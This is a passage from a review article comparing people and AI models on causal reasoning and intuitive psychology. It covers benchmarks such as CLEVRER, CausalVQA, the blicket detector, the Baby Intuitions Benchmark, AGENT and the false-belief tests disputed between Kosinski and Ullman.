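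| Location of a sound, computer-made clips | 94.5% | 49.9% |
| Simon: match lights to tones | 90.3% | 66.1% |
| Random Walk: where characters end up | 84.7% | 60.9% |
| 3-Cups: which cup hides the ball | 84.4% | 50.8% |

Guessing would give 50% in every row. On the nine simpler tasks, people average 94.8%. Gemini 4 Argon averages 65.3%, about the same as the team's own audio-visual model (65.5%). The comparison includes Google's models and two open ones, Qwen3-Omni and AV-Flamingo, but not GPT-6 or Claude.

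Some of the gap comes from what the models receive. They see only about two to five frames per second. When people watched at two frames per second, their accuracy on timing fell to 72.1% for computer-made clips and 83.8% for real ones, which is only about eight points above Gemini on the real clips. Some models also receive only one audio channel, so they can't locate a sound as people do, by comparing what each ear hears. Neither limitation explains the result for materials. People still identified the material correctly about 95% of the time at two frames per second, while Gemini's score dropped from 79.0% on real clips to 58.5% on computer-made ones, which differ only in the material. Villar-Corrales's team suspects that chatbots recognise a familiar object and recall its usual sound instead of working out the material from what they see and hear.

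The last three tasks differ in how much a model has to keep track of. In Simon, one mismatched tone is enough to reject an answer. In Random Walk, characters move around a grid, and counting how often each sound occurs is enough, because the order of the moves doesn't affect where they finish. When the researchers hinted that counting would work, Gemini's score rose from 60.9% to 75.7%, so it could use the method but didn't reliably find it. In 3-Cups, the order of the swaps does matter, so a player has to follow the hidden ball through every swap. People answered correctly 84.4% of the time, and no model did better than guessing.

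## Causal reasoning

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) illustrates with aspirin. Questions on the lowest rung are about which things occur together, such as how often people with headaches take aspirin. Those on the middle rung are about what happens if someone acts, such as whether taking an aspirin will help. Those on the top rung are about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, such as whether yesterday's headache would have gone away if the sufferer had taken an aspirin.

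### Three questions about one playroom

Each rung requires more knowledge than the one below. Suppose older and younger children have each built 50 block towers. The older children built more carefully and used more glue. Someone then bumps every table.

| Builder | Glue | Towers | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older child | Yes | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Older child | No | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Younger child | Yes | 10 | 5 (50%) |
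| Younger child | No | 40 | 12 (30%) |

You can read the association between glue and survival directly from the table. Of the 50 glued towers, 41 survived (82%), compared with 19 of the 50 unglued ones (38%).

If you glued every tower, 70% would stand: 90% of the half built by older children and 50% of the half built by younger ones. The observed figure for glued towers is higher, at 82%, because older children, who build more carefully, made most of them. With no glue anywhere, 50% would stand, so glue adds 20 percentage points, not 44. Pearl writes P(stands | glued) for the 82% and P(stands | do(glued)) for the 70%. To calculate the second figure, you have to know that the builder's age affects both the gluing and the building. Otherwise you need an experiment in which a coin toss decides which towers get glue.

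Suppose a younger child built a tower without glue and it fell. Would it have stood with glue? Even a perfect experiment can't settle this, because nobody can give the same tower the same bump both with and without glue. The experiment shows only that 30 of every 100 such towers survive without glue and 50 with it. If glue never does any harm, it saves 20 of the 70 that would otherwise fall, so the chance that this tower would have stood is 29%. But glue also makes a tower rigid, and a rigid tower may topple in one piece where a loose one would have settled. At the extreme, glue would bring down all 30 towers that survive without it and save 50 of the 70 that fall, which raises the chance to 71%. Both possibilities fit the experiment, so the answer depends on how glue affects individual towers.

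*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that data alone often can't settle a counterfactual question. *CausalT5k* (2026), a set of written test questions, describes the usual method, which is to infer the hidden facts of the case from what happened, change one thing, and work out what would follow if the rest stayed the same. Some of its questions have no definite answer, so it offers "conditional" as a third option besides "valid" and "invalid". A model that always answers "valid" or "invalid" will get these questions wrong, however plausible its explanation.

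### Would the ball have gone in anyway?

Psychologists have studied how people judge causes by showing them colliding balls. In a typical clip, ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. Did A cause B to go through? According to the counterfactual simulation account, which Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues developed, people answer by imagining the scene without A. The more certain they are that the outcome would have been different, the more they see A as its cause. In symbols,

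P(A caused the outcome) = P(outcome without A ≠ actual outcome | what happened).

Suppose that B would have gone through the gate with probability 0.2 if there had been no collision. B did go through after the collision, so the outcome would have been different without it with probability 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and people should judge A a cause to degree 0.8. If B had missed after the collision, people should judge only to degree 0.2 that A prevented it from going through, because B would probably have missed anyway.

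The 0.2 can come from people's own estimates or from a noisy physics engine like the one Battaglia's team used for towers. The engine removes A and repeatedly nudges B's direction at random from the moment the balls would have met. If B goes through the gate in 20 runs out of 100, the probability is 0.2. The researchers also stretch the predictions to fit the rating scale, so the account predicts which collisions people will rate higher, but not exact ratings such as 80 out of 100.

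In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues showed 18 clips to three groups of ten people. One group rated whether B would have gone through without A, another rated whether A caused or prevented the outcome, and the third rated only how cleanly B went through or missed. The first group's ratings closely predicted the second group's (a correlation of 0.92). How narrowly B actually went through or missed made no difference to the causal ratings. The causal ratings followed what people imagined would have happened without A, even when they imagined it wrongly. When B would have only narrowly gone through or missed without A, people tended to think it would have missed, and the causal ratings showed the same bias.

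The researchers also tracked where people looked. Before the balls met, 23% of the causal group's eye movements landed near the path B would have taken without A, though nobody had mentioned that path to them. The figure was 22% for people who judged that path and 6% for those who judged only the actual outcome. People in the causal group looked there more often when the imagined outcome was close, which is when they would most need to check.

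These glances came before the collision, so strictly speaking people were predicting where B was heading rather than reimagining the past. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that anyone who expects a causal question does best to work out what would happen without the collision while B is still on its original course. The reply is convincing, because people who judged only the outcome watched the same clips and rarely looked where B was heading. The difference between the groups was large, though each group had few participants.

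The main rival theory is that a cause passes something, such as force, to its effect, so people can judge causes without imagining what would have happened otherwise. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, tested this with pairs of clips that showed the same events but differed in what would have happened without A. People's causal ratings differed sharply within the pairs, which force alone can't explain. They also cite a 2009 experiment in which a toy train knocks down a house of cards. People's ratings depended mostly on whether the cards would have fallen anyway, and it made no difference whether someone had pushed the train or had only opened a gate to let a moving train through.

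Imagining the scene without a candidate cause doesn't work as a test when another cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Billy and Suzy throw stones that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either stone alone would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Billy's throw, and also without Suzy's, so by this test neither child caused it to break. The 2021 version of the account therefore adds three tests. A ball is a "how-cause" if shifting its starting position slightly would change exactly when or where the outcome happened. It is "sufficient" if it would have made the difference to whether the outcome happened with no other candidate present, and "robust" if it would still have done so with the other candidates slightly displaced. The table shows the simulated results for a target ball, E, that goes through the gate.

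| What happens | Ball | Needed for the outcome | How-cause | Sufficient | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B hits A, which knocks E in | B | 1.00 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| B hits A, which knocks E in | A | 0.34 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| A and B hit E together, and either would have been enough | A | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| B knocks A out of E's path | B | 0.79 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.72 |

The researchers use people's ratings to estimate how much each test matters, rather than specifying it in advance. This makes a good fit easier to achieve and so less impressive, but the account still fit better than an alternative based only on features of what actually happened.

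### The blicket detector

Gerstenberg's account describes how people judge causes when they already know how a scene works. To study how children gain such knowledge, the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector in 2000, a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Children have to work out which objects are blickets by trying different ones or watching an experimenter try them. In some versions any single blicket starts the machine, and in others it needs two together.

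The second rule is harder to discover. Suppose you know that two of four blocks are blickets, but not which two or which rule applies. With six possible pairs and two rules, there are 12 possibilities. If you put one block on the machine and it lights up, that block must be a blicket and one blicket must be enough, so only three possibilities remain. If it stays dark, nine remain. The first result gives 2 bits of information (log₂ 12/3) and the second about 0.4 (log₂ 12/9). When the machine needs both blickets, every block tried alone leaves it dark. After three such tests you know the rule, but any of the six pairs could still be the blickets.

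Earlier experiments found that preschool children readily learn that the machine needs two objects, while adults tend to assume that one is enough. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) reports that language models struggled to identify the blickets from a written record of children's tests, although young children had learned the rule from the same evidence. Later, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, let models choose their own tests. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), these models reliably found the easier rule, that one object is enough, but failed on the harder one, that two are needed, much as adults do.

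In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six models the same task, renaming the blickets "nexioms" so that familiarity with earlier experiments would help less. Learners could test any combination of the four objects and stop when they liked. The table shows how often they identified both the right objects and the right rule.

| Learner | One object is enough | Both objects are needed |
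|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. When it succeeded on the harder one, it needed slightly fewer tests than successful adults did (10.4 on average, compared with 11.2). Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the top human explorers on the harder rule, but they picked those people, six for each rule, because they had done best. Each model made 24 attempts per rule, but these were four tries at each of only six pairs of objects, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the number of attempts suggests. Even so, GPT-5 came out in 2025, so this small version of the task is unlikely to challenge the best models by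 late 2026.

The adults' results also show that how a learner gets evidence matters. Under the harder rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. A third group planned tests but saw the results of other people's tests instead, and only 12% succeeded. The models in the 2023 comparison hadn't chosen their tests either, but had worked from records of the children's tests.

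A correct final answer also shows little about how a learner looked for it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts the task to measure how a model searches. The model has to alternate between stating a guess and running a test, and the researchers count how often it tries combinations that don't fit its current guess. A model that tries only combinations that fit may never get evidence that its guess is too narrow.

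### Prediction and counterfactuals in video

*CLEVRER* (2019) was the first well-known video test to separate four kinds of question. Its short computer-generated videos show simple solids colliding. They come with about 220,000 descriptive questions, 34,000 about which event was responsible for another, 14,000 about what will happen next, and 37,000 counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened without a certain object. Researchers still use the test; *Asking the World* (2026), for example, evaluates a new system on 1,000 of its videos.

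To answer a counterfactual question, a program has to go back, remove an object and work out which later events would change, whereas prediction requires it to continue the motion it has just seen. The program in *Think before You Simulate* (2025) reduces the amount of simulation needed by keeping each remaining object on its filmed path until the removal could have affected it, and simulating only from then on.

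CLEVRER's counterfactual questions are easier in one respect than the question about the fallen tower. The viewer can see every object from the start, and collisions follow fixed laws, so there are few hidden facts to infer. A program with a good physics simulator could answer by running the scene again without the object. In such a scene, "what would have happened?" and "what would happen if you tried it?" have the same answer, so a test can't be used to distinguish the top two rungs.

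*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, tests causal reasoning about everyday life with clips that people filmed from their own point of view while cooking, climbing, repairing bicycles or playing sports. It has 793 questions, each with five possible answers. To discourage guessing, every question comes in two versions with reworded and reordered options, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. The researchers also dropped questions that a language model could answer without seeing the video, about 39% of those remaining at that stage. For comparison, 273 people answered the questions.

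| Type of question | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: what happened | 91% | 76% | 65% |
| Planning: steps towards a goal, or reasons for an action | 84% | 69% | 54% |
| Anticipation: what happens next | 84% | 45% | 37% |
| Counterfactual: what if something had gone differently | 77% | 49% | 47% |
| Hypothetical: what else could happen here | 76% | 52% | 34% |

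These models were furthest behind people on anticipation questions, not counterfactual ones, which suggests that the top rung is not their main obstacle. One likely reason for the gap on anticipation is that many of those questions depend on which way someone is moving, and GPT-4o and Gemini received only ten still frames from each clip, which lasted 25 seconds on average. Foss's team had also turned off Gemini's option to reason before answering.

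The gap between people and models is also smaller than it looks. No person answered both versions of a question, and the human scores seem to show how often single answers were right. Scoring the models the same way would raise their results by roughly 10 to 12 points. Removing questions on which people's most common answer differed from the official one also raised the human scores. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones have improved a great deal on the intuitive physics benchmark IntPhys 2.

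Some of the questions don't need much causal reasoning. For example, Foss and colleagues label this question about a basketball player as counterfactual: if the ball gets away, is there another one available? A second ball is lying on the floor nearby, so a model only has to detect it. The set has only 89 counterfactual questions, so a few like this could noticeably affect the score.

Newer benchmarks define the types more strictly. The test in *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025) has three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the model has to check that one event caused the next and didn't merely come before it, then work out how changing the first event would affect the second. For *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026), annotators wrote separate questions about perceiving, anticipating and intervening, and drew an accompanying diagram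 of causes and effects. Researchers can use such a diagram to check whether a model gave the right answer for the right reason.

### Causal questions in text

Written tests can measure causal reasoning without requiring a machine to see. CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, covers all three rungs with short stories that state the relevant probabilities, so a fixed procedure can calculate each answer. In a related test, Corr2Cause, models must work out what causes what from a list of which things are correlated. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, 17 language models, including GPT-4, scored near chance on it in 2024. Models trained specially for the task performed poorly when the questions changed.

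*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 language models with people on 11 kinds of judgement about an effect with two possible causes. Suppose a tower falls whenever someone bumps it or a block is missing, and never otherwise, and each cause independently occurs 10% of the time. If you hear that the tower fell, the chance that a block was missing rises from 10% to 53% (0.1/0.19). If you also hear that someone bumped it, the chance drops back to 10%, because the bump already explains the fall. People tend to lower their estimate too little. They also tend to treat one cause as a sign of the other, even when they don't know whether the effect occurred.

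Most of the models did not share these biases. They followed the stated rules more strictly, while people seemed to allow for causes the problem hadn't mentioned, which can be reasonable. If something unmentioned also makes the tower fall half the time, the correct drop is only from 17% to 10%. On these tasks, a model can give more correct answers than people under the puzzle's rules but score lower on human agreement, partly because people know that such descriptions are usually incomplete.

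### Can causal reasoning be tested by itself?

In *Mental Jenga*, Zhou, Smith and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures of block towers with one black block among red ones. Some people predicted how many red blocks would fall off the table if the black one weren't there. Others rated how responsible the black block was for the red ones staying on the table. Nothing moves in these pictures, so the theory that causes pass force to their effects has trouble explaining how a block could be responsible for anything.

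Zhou and colleagues propose that people make these judgements by imagining the black block removed. Their model uses a physics engine to simulate the removal many times, with some randomness in where the blocks sit, how much the removal disturbs those above, and how they collide. The black block's predicted responsibility rises with the percentage of runs in which each red block falls, averaged across the red blocks. If three red blocks fell in 90%, 60% and 0% of the runs, the average would be 50%. The simulation matched people's judgements better than a formula based on visible features, such as the height of the tower and the position of the black block.

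When a model rates the black block's responsibility wrongly, researchers could ask it both of Zhou's questions and check whether its ratings follow from its predictions. This would show whether its physics or its causal reasoning is at fault. A model that wrongly predicts a total collapse, and therefore rates the black block fully responsible, has poor physics but sound causal reasoning. If it predicts the collapse correctly but gives every block the same rating, its causal reasoning is at fault. People did well on a similar check in the experiment with colliding balls, where their mistakes about B's path carried over into their causal ratings.

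The theory behind these experiments also suggests that causal reasoning is only partly separate from intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg (2024) lists three things people need for causal reasoning: a mental model of the world, the ability to change something in it, and the ability to simulate the consequences. For balls and blocks, a physics engine supplies the model and the simulation, but it can't identify a cause until someone adds the step of removing or altering an object. For questions about people, the mental model has to come from intuitive psychology. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, extends the account to agents who choose which path to take.

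Video tests easily mix the domains. Foss and colleagues set out to avoid testing reasoning about mental states, yet their planning questions include why someone did something, and some of their anticipation questions depend on what people usually do. *CaST-Bench* (2026) at least puts physical and social counterfactuals in separate categories. The blicket detector comes closest to testing causal reasoning alone, because knowing physics or psychology doesn't help anyone guess which objects start the machine. But it also requires a learner to remember earlier results and eliminate possibilities systematically.

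*YoCausal* (2026) ranks AI video generators on causality and compares the result with their ranking on a test of intuitive physics. The two rankings agree only in part, and the paper concludes from this that causal understanding is more than physical intuition. That may be true, but two imperfect tests of a single ability would also produce somewhat different rankings. Better evidence would be a model that correctly predicts what happens when a block is removed from a tower but can't say what the block was holding up, and another that can say what it was holding up but can't predict what happens.

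## Intuitive psychology

To judge what someone would have done in different circumstances, people need some idea of what that person wanted and believed. They get it from intuitive psychology, which has several layers. These layers appear in children at different ages, and a machine may have some but not others.

| Layer | What the observer works out | Age of children in the studies |
|---|---|---|
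| Detecting agents | That something moves and acts by itself | Newborns |
| Attributing goals | What the agent is trying to reach | 5–12 months |
| Weighing costs against rewards | How much the agent wants it, given the effort or danger it accepts | 12–15 months |
| Attributing false beliefs | What the agent wrongly takes to be true | 3–6 years |

Newborns prefer to look at faces, eyes and living movement, according to *When shapes are more than shapes*. Within a couple of days of birth, they also turn towards simple shapes that change speed or start moving without a push. Adults also respond to moving shapes that have no faces. In a film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, two triangles and a circle move around a flat scene, and viewers see the large triangle chasing the other two shapes.

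*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment on babies' understanding of goals, published by Amanda Woodward in 1998. Babies aged five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the babies looked longer when the hand reached for the bear on the left than when it reached for the ball on the right. They seem to have expected the person to reach for the same toy rather than to the same place.

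Slightly older infants also consider the danger of pursuing a goal. *Dangerous Ground* reports that babies of 12 to 15 months infer how much an agent values something from how far the agent could fall while getting it, even if they never see the agent fall.

The standard test of false beliefs is a story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer "the basket", the child has to set aside their own knowledge of where the marble is. Experimenters also ask where the marble is now and where it was at first, to check that the child followed the story. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, say that the ability to understand false beliefs begins to develop at three to four years and becomes stable only at five or six. Some researchers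 have found earlier signs by measuring where infants look, but others doubt that those results are reliable. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states "theory of mind", and many tests with that name are mainly about beliefs.

### Reasoning back from actions to goals

Inverse planning is the mathematical form of the model-based account of intuitive psychology. It assumes that an agent plans sensibly, choosing the actions that maximize reward minus cost. An observer who sees only the actions can then ask which rewards would have made them sensible.

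Suppose an agent pays a cost of 5 to fetch parcel A when parcel B would have cost 2. If the choice was sensible, A's reward minus its cost was at least as high as B's:

R_A − 5 ≥ R_B − 2, so R_A − R_B ≥ 3.

A is therefore worth at least 3 more than B to the agent. It might be worth far more, since the agent might have chosen A even at a much higher cost. Another choice can set an upper limit. If the cost of A rises to 8 and the agent chooses B, A is worth at most 6 more than B.

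Agents sometimes choose badly, so researchers usually assume only that they are more likely to take the better option. For the two parcels, a common formula is

P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − 3))),

where d is how much more the agent values A than B, and β is how reliably it picks the better option. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost never makes a mistake. The observer can now use Bayes' rule to work out d. In this table, β is 1 and the observer begins by treating four values of d as equally likely.

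| Extra value of A (d) | Before any choice | Chance of choosing A | After seeing A chosen once | After seeing A chosen twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% | 2% | under 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% | 13% | 5% |
| 4 | 25% | 73% | 37% | 35% |
| 6 | 25% | 95% | 48% | 60% |

After one choice, there is still about a one-in-six chance that A wasn't worth the extra cost and the agent made a mistake. After two, the chance is about one in twenty. The observer can also predict what the agent will do in new situations. After seeing only one choice, the observer can predict with 96% probability that the agent will take A if both parcels cost the same next time.

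The same method can recover beliefs. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched an agent look for lunch on a campus where food trucks could park in two places, which the agent couldn't see at the same time. Suppose the agent walks past a Korean truck, goes far enough to see what is parked around the corner, and comes back to eat Korean food. The detour makes sense only if the agent hoped to find something it liked better. People and a Bayesian model each judged, from a single path like this, what the agent wanted and what it had believed about the trucks.

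The weak point is the assumption that people plan sensibly. The β in the formula allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones through habit, haste or ignorance. If someone takes a long route to a café out of habit, an observer who assumes they planned it will overestimate how much they like the coffee.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) so that both infants and machines could take it. Its silent cartoons show simple shapes moving around a grid, viewed from above. Each episode begins with eight videos in which an agent behaves consistently, for example by always going to the same one of two objects. A final video shows the agent doing something expected or unexpected. As in tests of intuitive physics, researchers score neural networks by prediction error, using the highest error in each final video. Guessing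 would score 50%.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues gave the test to 11-month-olds over video calls (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023). Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues built an inverse-planning model for the same test (*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2022). The table compares the infants with that model and with a network that predicts the next frame of video.

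| Unexpected event | Did infants look reliably longer at it? | Video network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to its usual place, where the other object now is | Yes | 47.6% | 99.7% |
| The original agent, rather than a new one, switches objects | No | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| The agent switches objects though it could still reach the usual one | No | 74.0% | 99.7% |
| The agent takes its old detour after the barrier has gone | Yes | 99.2% | 94.9% |
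| The agent fetches a key it no longer needs | No | 79.9% | 98.5% |

The main experiment had 58 infants, with 47 to 49 on each task. The result for goals was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), but a smaller experiment had already found the same thing. Some of the other results may be due to the videos. For instance, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending, where it may have caught the infants' attention. The infants had also never handled anything like the key, whereas earlier studies of tool use mostly used familiar tools or let infants try them first.

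In a sixth task, the agent had taken pointless detours from the start. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even this agent to act efficiently later. The evidence is weak because the infants were not reliably surprised when it took another detour. The researchers rely on finding no significant difference between the infants' reactions to this agent and to an efficient one, but a small or noisy experiment would often find no significant difference even if one existed.

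None of the three networks in the study matched the infants closely. A model that showed no surprise at anything would have come closer (an average gap of 0.14, against 0.30 to 0.49 for the networks). This comparison is a little unfair because it also penalises the networks for reacting more strongly than infants to an inefficient detour, which is hardly evidence that they failed to understand it. Their errors on goals are more informative. The video network usually predicted that an agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. Another network was right on only 26.3% of the goal pairs, well below chance, because it had learned the object's location instead of the object itself. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, later found that a newer type of network, a video transformer, matched infants more closely but still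 made errors.

Zhi-Xuan's model starts with uncertain estimates of which object the agent prefers and how efficient the agent is, and updates both over the eight videos. It registers surprise if the final video forces a large change in either estimate or is very improbable given the earlier ones. The model is good evidence that inverse planning is enough to solve the tasks, but weaker evidence about infants, who showed no reliable expectation on most of them. It also had help that infants don't get. Its designers gave it the exact position of every shape and built in goals, planning and the rule that agents ignore objects they can't reach, whereas the networks had to learn from about 28,000 training episodes.

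### AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design with three-dimensional animations and compared machines with adults. Two of its four scenarios cover preferences and efficient movement. In a third, an agent jumps while a screen hides part of its path. The screen then drops, and viewers should be surprised if there was nothing to jump over.

The fourth scenario is a version of the parcel problem. The agent climbs a medium wall but not a high one to reach one object, and a low wall but not a medium one to reach another. If climbing the low, medium and high walls takes 2, 5 and 8 units of effort, the first object is worth between 5 and 8 units to the agent and the second between 2 and 5. An observer who has never seen the two objects together should therefore expect the agent to choose the first when both are equally easy to reach.

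Shu's team asked 300 adults to rate how surprising the test videos were, from 0 to 100. Individual adults rated the surprising video higher than the expected one 91% of the time, and the surprising video had the higher average rating in every pair. The team then tested ToMnet-G, a neural network that learns to predict an agent's path from its earlier behaviour, and BIPaCK, a program that combines inverse planning with a physics engine.

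| Training videos | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| Every type of video | 90% | 96% |
| One type of video left out | 65% | 94% |
| One whole scenario left out | 71% | 94% |

With full training, ToMnet-G was about as accurate as people, but its accuracy was low on different types of video. Across the 13 types, its accuracy had almost no correlation with people's (0.06, compared with 0.55 for BIPaCK). In the scenario about preferences, it was always right when the preferred object was also the easier one to reach in the test video, but only 57% to 67% of the time when both objects were equally hard to reach. Shu and colleagues concluded that it had learned to predict that agents would avoid difficult obstacles, a shortcut that doesn't require knowing what the agent likes.

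ToMnet-G's lowest score, 5%, was on a type of video missing from its training, in which the surprising agent moves straight through a wall. The model nearly always rated this as less surprising than going around or over the wall. This is as much a failure of intuitive physics as of intuitive psychology, because an observer can't tell which path is efficient without knowing that walls are solid.

BIPaCK's success depends on its built-in knowledge of physics and planning, and both programs received the exact positions of objects instead of having to find them in the video. Learning without such knowledge can take an enormous amount of data. The original ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that a baby learning this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations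 a day.

### The dispute over false beliefs

Neither benchmark covers reasoning about false beliefs, which researchers have mostly used written stories to test in language models. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve classic false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-olds, and argued that the ability had emerged in language models without anyone designing it.

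In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. When the story continued with what she believed was in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When it continued with her opening the bag and looking inside, the model gave "popcorn" 100%. In another story, John leaves a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability that John would look in the basket.

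In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman, who co-wrote the 2016 article, changed these stories so that the character should no longer have the false belief, and found that GPT-3.5 still attributed it to the character.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
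| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Other continuations of the same stories sometimes gave different results. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn when the sentence was about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had at first reported a mistake here too, but traced it to an extra space between two sentences. A model that reasoned about Sam's beliefs shouldn't be so sensitive to spacing.

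Kosinski argued that either language models have theory of mind or the tests psychologists have used for decades don't measure it. Ullman replied that a test can be valid for people but misleading for machines, because there is reason to think that people and machines solve it in different ways. Ullman also argued that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a program answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

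The comparison fits GPT-3.5, which failed in the same way on story after story. But a failure is evidence against an ability only if those who have the ability would be unlikely to fail. Someone who understands multiplication may still get 213 × 261 wrong without a pencil. Ullman also chose the altered stories to expose failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures were.

The paper Kosinski published in 2024 was more cautious about the level the models had reached. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, a score comparable to that of six-year-olds. This doesn't contradict Ullman's results, which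 were for the older GPT-3.5.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, investigated the transparent bag story by changing it a little at a time. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. On this account, a model may be able to reason about beliefs but miss the fact that would correct them. This is a narrower failure, but still one of intuitive psychology, since knowing what other people can see is part of understanding them.

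### Would people fail the altered stories too?

Ullman based the correct answers on principles that young children already understand, rather than on people's responses to the stories. One could therefore object that people might fail too. A reader who recognises the plot could easily miss the word "transparent" and give the usual answer.

The closest human data come from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). In its passages, one character moves an object that another has put away. In half of them, the other character sees the move, so the correct answer is the new location. These passages check for the mistake GPT-3.5 made, but without the unusual details of Ullman's stories. Each of 613 people completed one passage, and about 82.7% answered correctly. Adults are far from perfect on such simple stories, so it would be unfair to demand 100%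 from a machine.

However, people's best-known error goes in the opposite direction from GPT-3.5's. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom in which adults who knew where an object was overestimated the probability that someone with a false belief about its location would search there. In Ullman's stories about the cat, this bias would push people towards the correct answer, since the characters know or can see where the cat is.

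Trott and colleagues found that both people and language models are more likely to attribute a false belief when a passage ends with "John thinks the book is in the..." than with "John looks for the book in the...". The word "thinks" seems to suggest that John is wrong. Ullman's stories often ended with what someone "thinks" or "believes", so their wording may have misled the model slightly and might mislead people too. But the people in Trott's experiment responded more strongly than any of the models to whether the character had seen the move. These controls give good reason to expect people to make some mistakes on the altered stories, but no reason to expect them to be nearly certain of the wrong answer, as GPT-3.5 was.

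### Wider comparisons with people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people, and sometimes outperformed them, at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* notes that both people and models scored close to the maximum on false beliefs, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

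The models' results on faux pas were less straightforward. In these stories, someone says something hurtful without realising it, such as criticising curtains that their host has just bought. GPT-4 did poorly and LLaMA2 did better than people, but this ranking proved misleading when Strachan's team varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the relevant fact. LLaMA2's advantage was illusory, and may have come from a tendency to say that people don't know things, which happens to be correct in a faux pas story. GPT-4 could work out the likely answer but tended not to commit to it.

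*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. "I think that you believe that she knows" has three levels, and the questions went up to six. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at the sixth level. Few everyday situations require six levels, and people may fail there because they lose track of the sentence, which gives an advantage to a machine that can reread the text.

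Even a long list of successes doesn't show how the models produce their answers. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), recommends borrowing methods from research on animals. Scientists in that field try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and gather evidence from many kinds of experiment.

### Newer models, games and pictures

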